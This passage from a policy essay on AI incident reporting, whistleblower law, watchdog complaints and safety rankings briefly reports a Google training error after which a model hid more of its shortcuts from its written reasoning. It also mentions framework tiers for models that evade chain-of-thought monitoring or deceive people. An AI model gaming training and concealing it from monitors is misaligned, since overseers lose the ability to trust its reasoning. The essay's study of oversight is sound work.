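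If the company fires her and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. If she does, the company must prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay her legal fees if she wins.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates on the company's response, and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter. A director named in a complaint doesn't see it. This internal process may matter more than the right to go to the state, because many employees would rather get a problem fixed than start a lawsuit.

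The AI law's protection may not cover an engineer outside the safety team who sees the logs, though California's general whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct. The AI law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. Its protection refers to employees, so staff at an outside testing firm, such as Irregular, would probably have to rely on other laws.

Illinois has similar protections, including an anonymous internal channel, according to Levi and colleagues. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's rules on internal reporting as stronger than those in the earlier laws. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's AI law has no whistleblower protections, so an employee there would have to rely on other statutes for protection.

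Whistleblowers raise the chance that a hidden incident comes out, which makes it riskier for a company to stay silent. But they can't report what nobody has noticed. There is also no public evidence yet on how often they use the law, because California won't publish its first summary of their reports until 2027 at the earliest.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

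The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a confidential reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA's analysts read each report, may call the person who sent it, and then remove identifying details. They issue warnings about urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database.

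A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for it. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and it doesn't apply to a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation of its rules during the previous five years. The FAA can still investigate using other evidence and put a violation on the pilot's record. Aviation workers now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA has received more than two million in total.

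The number of reports doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, since people choose whether to report and some do it mainly for the legal protection. It also doesn't prove that the protection caused them to report. Denmark provides better evidence. In 2001, it required aviation staff to report incidents but promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment to those who did so within 72 hours, except after accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports the year before the new system began and 980 in its first year. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but more dangerous flying is very unlikely to explain a 65-fold increase in one year.

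Under Illinois's AI law, incident reports go directly to the Attorney General, who is also the only official who can sue a developer under the act. In New York, the office that receives the reports must consider passing them on to the Attorney General. None of the three state AI laws guarantees a lighter penalty for a company that reports promptly.

For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the FAA's program for airlines is a closer model than aviation's protections for individual pilots. An airline can generally avoid a fine if it reports an unintentional violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a fix the agency accepts. A similar rule for AI could encourage honest reporting by sparing a developer the state's fine if it reported an incident before the victim or the press did and gave investigators its logs. The rule should not cover reckless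 conduct, and victims should keep their right to sue, so that developers could still have to pay damages for break-ins.

### Side effects of drugs

Once a drug is on sale, its maker has 15 days to send the FDA any report it receives of a side effect that is both serious and unexpected. Sending a report doesn't count as admitting that the drug caused the harm, which removes one reason for companies to hesitate. Doctors and patients can report too, but US law generally doesn't require them to. The FDA receives around two million reports a year.

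Even so, most side effects go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 and found that the typical reporting system missed 94% of side effects. Even for serious reactions, the median share that general practitioners failed to report was about 80%. Doctors are busy, and they often can't tell whether the drug or the illness caused a symptom. A rare and distinctive reaction is easier to spot than a few extra heart attacks among elderly patients, which is partly why it took large trials to settle whether Vioxx caused heart attacks.

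AI incident reporting has the same weakness. A company that suffers a break-in may never learn that an AI model was responsible, just as a doctor may not connect a heart attack with a painkiller. The best evidence is usually in the developer's logs. Drug regulators have responded to under-reporting by searching health records for patterns instead of waiting for reports. The AI equivalent would be routine searches of test logs, with an auditor checking a sample.

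News coverage also affects how often people report problems. Doctors tend to send in more reports about a drug after a public warning, even if the drug is no more dangerous than before. A rise in AI incident reports after July 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that models had become harder to control. Officials should expect the most careful developers to report the most incidents, at least at first, and shouldn't rank companies by the raw count.

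### An error that Google chose to disclose

Some of the most useful bad news involves no victim and falls outside every reporting law. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google described a mistake in one of its training runs. It had meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before answering. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

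Someone reading only the model's written reasoning would have thought the training had worked. The finding matters to every developer that relies on this reasoning to catch misbehavior, and Google gave it as an example of why it avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

Disclosing this was much easier than what Anthropic did in July. Nobody outside Google had been harmed, so there was no one to compensate and little for a prosecutor to pursue, and the episode supported a policy that Google already had. The disclosure is good evidence that developers will share technical mistakes when they have little to lose. It is much weaker evidence about whether Google would voluntarily report a break-in at another company, where the legal risks would be closer to those that OpenAI and Anthropic now face.

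## Do public campaigns and rankings change what developers do?

A company that hides a failure faces no consequences for it unless someone outside notices. Campaigners, academics and journalists can compare a developer's promises with its conduct and rank it against its competitors. They can't fine it or demand its records, but they can complain to officials who have legal powers. They can also appeal to legislators, voters and the people the developer depends on, such as its customers and staff.

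Public campaigns and rankings have sometimes changed what developers do within days, usually when the demand was specific and easy to meet. There is much less evidence that they have led developers to run better safety tests. It is also hard to tell what caused a change, because campaigns have often coincided with new laws or developers' existing plans. Medicine offers better evidence, because anyone can count the missing trial results before and after a campaign.

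### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project is a small watchdog nonprofit that checks whether AI companies keep their promises. California's SB 53 made this work more important by giving some of those promises legal force.

The Midas Project made its first complaint under SB 53 in February 2026, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

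Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's defense that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

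Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety campaign group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Even if OpenAI read its rule correctly, it explained that reading only when it had a model to release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the framework that California law requires. It covers four categories of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also describes risk tiers, numbered one to three. In the loss-of-control category, for example, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought.

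On September 14, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini reports that OpenAI had released three major models since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the models' system cards assigned a tier in any of the four categories. OpenAI had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for hacking, but the Midas Project pointed out that that framework has no loss-of-control assessment.

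OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations.

The wording of the new framework helps both sides. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, so that part of the complaint is weak. OpenAI also promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and to publish details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", so it can argue that it never promised to publish a tier for every model.

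The complaint is much stronger on loss of control. OpenAI's framework says the company currently estimates how likely and severe this risk is, and reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If OpenAI made such an assessment for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary, and if it made none, it seems to have broken its framework. OpenAI could rebut this argument by pointing to a summary outside the system card, but its reply to Forlini did not mention one.

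By early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced no action on either complaint. He sued OpenAI in November, but that suit grew out of the attack on Hugging Face, which he was already investigating in August, a month before the second complaint, so it can't be credited to the watchdog.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It published a short one on April 16 and a fuller one later that month. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Google said the first release was only experimental.

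The campaign group PauseAI organized an open letter to Google DeepMind, which 60 members of the UK Parliament signed in late August. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online. They said the release set a dangerous precedent and asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google told *TIME* magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

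Google has since published more promptly. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it released a model card the same day, along with a report on tests under its Frontier Safety Framework. Google called that launch a preview, so it no longer treated an early release as a reason to delay publication.

The letter probably didn't cause this change. On August 1, four weeks before the letter, Google had already published a card for another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, on the day it launched. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect the next day, and Google had just agreed to sign the EU's code of practice. In September, California passed a law that would soon make late reports illegal. Criticism in the spring may have influenced Google, but the company had strong legal reasons to change anyway.

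### Pressure from people a company depends on

Campaigns have worked faster when a company needed something from the people complaining. The clearest case began with an employee at OpenAI, which used to ask departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, potentially worth millions of dollars.

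Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign one of the agreements, and the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on them in May 2024. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, responded publicly the next day. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

Altman said OpenAI had already been fixing its paperwork for about a month. That may be true of the forms for employees who would leave in the future, but it doesn't explain why, within days of the story, OpenAI released former employees from agreements they had signed years earlier. No new law was about to require this. OpenAI was competing for researchers who could easily work elsewhere, and it gave up little by changing the policy. The change matters for safety testing because former staff are among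 the few people who can say whether a system card left something out.

Customers can also apply pressure. In early 2026, many ChatGPT users threatened to cancel their subscriptions over OpenAI's contract with the US Defense Department, and OpenAI amended the contract within days to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. But that controversy was easy to understand, and it would be much harder to organize a boycott over a missing risk tier.

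A campaign against OpenAI's restructuring succeeded in part because the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in late 2024 proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The Los Angeles Times article *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025) reports that more than 50 charities, foundations and labor groups petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta in April 2025 to investigate.

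In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. That statement is unusually good evidence of influence, though it doesn't show how much came from the petitioners and how much from the officials. *The OpenAI Files* (The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, 2025), a long dossier on OpenAI's conduct, came out in June, too late to have caused the reversal.

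Bonta cleared a revised plan that October in return for binding conditions, including a committee to review the safety of each model. Campaigners now monitor whether OpenAI meets those conditions. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) notes that OpenAI was required to appoint another director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and did so about six weeks before the deadline. Even so, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the board of the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), another campaign group, cites the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that the nonprofit may not be supervising the business independently enough, a condition OpenAI could fail even while meeting all those that campaigners can count.

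Rather than wait for officials to act, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits prepared a suit on November 12, 2026, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a California court to order changes in the companies' conduct. Private groups can't sue under SB 53, so they are using the same unfair competition law as Bonta. Unlike him, they will have to show that they lost money or property. If they can't, the case could end before a judge considers any safety evidence.

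### Two rankings of AI companies

#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness about how they built their model, what it can do and how people use it. For example, a company can earn points for disclosing the sources of its training data, the computing power it used or the results of its risk tests. Companies can contest a score before the researchers publish it.

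| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The rise in 2024 was partly real, because companies gave the researchers information they had never published before, on an average of about 17 indicators each. But the method had also changed. In 2023, the researchers searched for the information themselves, while in 2024 companies submitted reports, and those that declined were left off the list.

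The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and made some of them harder. Still, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, drops that seem too large for the new indicators alone to explain. IBM scored 95, so a high score was still possible. The biggest US developers ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

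#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, grades companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) states that its aim is to create "reputational pressure" to counteract the pressure to put profit first.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. They used 37 indicators in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They worked mostly from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth none.

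| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Summer 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| Winter 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| Summer 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

The top-ranked companies improved at first and then stopped, while those below them have changed rank more. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, lists Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the companies with the worst grades in the winter edition. By the following summer, Meta had risen two places to fourth and xAI had dropped three to seventh, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F.

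Small differences between editions mean little, because the indicators have changed each time and the grades depend on the reviewers' judgment. The overall grade can also hide an important change. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, as KQED noted. Anthropic dropped its central commitment in February 2026, between the last two editions, but its score fell by only 0.01. The reviewers may have given it credit for the risk reports it introduced at the same time.

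There is no clear public case of a company gaming either ranking, though both could be gamed. A developer can gain points by filling in a survey or publishing a policy it already had, which helps outsiders but doesn't make its models safer. Mistral, which came last, objected that the institute's criteria don't suit a company that lets people download its models. The institute replied that it had contacted Mistral many times and received no answer to its survey. Both could be right, but a company that ignores the survey loses a chance to explain why the criteria don't fit.

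A company can't tell from a C+ what it should change. The rankings would be more useful for improving testing if they scored narrower things, such as whether the company published every test named in its framework. That question has a factual answer, which the company can change by the next edition.

### How campaigners got missing trial results published

In January 2013, the physician Ben Goldacre, the *BMJ* and several other organizations launched AllTrials, a medical campaign with a similarly narrow demand, that researchers register every clinical trial and report its results. The drug company GSK joined within a month, and more than 700 organizations eventually signed. Campaigners also lobbied for the stricter EU law on trial reporting that passed in 2014.

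Goldacre's team at Oxford built websites to show which organizations were failing to report trial results. Their EU tracker, launched in 2018, automatically checks the European register and lists each sponsor's overdue trials by name. At launch, it covered 7,274 trials whose results were due, and sponsors had posted results for about half of them. Companies had posted 68% of theirs, while universities, hospitals and other noncommercial sponsors had posted 11%.

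The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee then took up the issue, publishing a critical report in October 2018. In early 2019 its chair, Norman Lamb, wrote to universities with overdue results and warned that he could call them to explain in Parliament. Keestra and colleagues (2022) found that, at the large UK universities they followed, the average share of due results on the register rose from about 29% in 2018 to about 91% in 2021.

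There were other pressures, including reminders from the European regulator, but the regulator sent those to sponsors across Europe. At the end of 2019, the campaign group TranspariMED found that German universities, which were subject to the same reporting rule, had still posted fewer than one in ten of the results they owed. They also appeared on the tracker, but no committee of their parliament was threatening to summon them. This comparison is the best evidence that political pressure made a difference in the UK.

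The evidence from the United States is similar. Goldacre's team launched a tracker of American trials with overdue results in February 2018, but DeVito and colleagues found no improvement after July of that year, and the FDA has never used its power to fine late sponsors. Publicly naming late sponsors seems to work much better when someone with authority reads the list and follows up.

A ranking can have a small effect without official backing. In 2019, Jennifer Miller and colleagues scored 12 large drug companies on how well they shared trial data, sent each one its draft score and gave it 30 days to improve. Several companies changed their policies, and the number that fully met the standard rose from three to four.

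Universities had mostly neglected to upload their results rather than hidden them, and one employee could clear a backlog in a few weeks. An AI developer that leaves out a test may have a commercial reason to do so. Campaigners should therefore expect less from developers, but they could use the same method. A public tracker could list every assessment a developer has promised in its framework, the date it was due and whether the developer published it. A legislative committee could then question companies about the missing assessments. The Midas Project's complaint about missing tiers resembles an entry in such a tracker, but no committee is known to have followed it up.

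### Industry's own campaigns

Developers and their investors can also organize, with far more money. The largest group on their side is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group spent millions of dollars on at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave a total of $50 million.

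OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. Some politicians the group supports want federal law to block state AI laws. If Congress did that, watchdogs could lose the California rule that makes it illegal for developers to violate their own safety frameworks, and their complaints would again be able to hurt only a developer's reputation.

Guardrails Alliance formed to counter Leading the Future. The newsletter *Transformer* judged that industry groups did poorly in the November elections and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Election spending is therefore weak evidence that either side changed what developers do.

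OpenAI has changed its public position on regulation, though. In August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. On September 9, it backed four more California bills. It said it had reconsidered some of them because of "the recent jump in capabilities", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Governor Newsom signed two of the four that same day, so the endorsement came too late to affect those two.

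Campaigners had wanted OpenAI to support such laws for years, and it began to do so within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. The attack and the investigations that followed explain the timing better than any campaign does. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer one predictable set of national rules. Campaigners may still have influenced the content of the new position, because they had already drafted and argued for many of the measures OpenAI adopted.

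### Who pays the campaigners

Watchdogs have conflicts of interest too. The Midas Project avoids the most obvious one by not accepting donations from the companies it monitors or from their leaders. The Future of Life Institute has closer ties to the companies it grades. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, was an early investor in Anthropic, which has come first in every edition of the institute's index. Elon Musk, whose company xAI got an F, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Outside reviewers assign the grades, and nothing suggests that either man influenced them, but the institute should state these ties next to the scores.

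The institute also campaigns against building superintelligent AI, and existential safety is one of the six categories in its ranking. Someone who considers that danger remote could reasonably give the category less weight and get a different ranking.

Developers fund campaigns for regulation as well as against it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety rules. The company may sincerely want those rules, but it could also afford to comply with them more easily than a smaller competitor could.

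In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project, as part of its legal fight with Musk. It wanted to know who funded them and whether Musk, a competitor, was involved. That was a fair question, but answering a subpoena is expensive for a group with a handful of staff. If campaign groups routinely named their donors, companies would have less excuse to demand the information in court.
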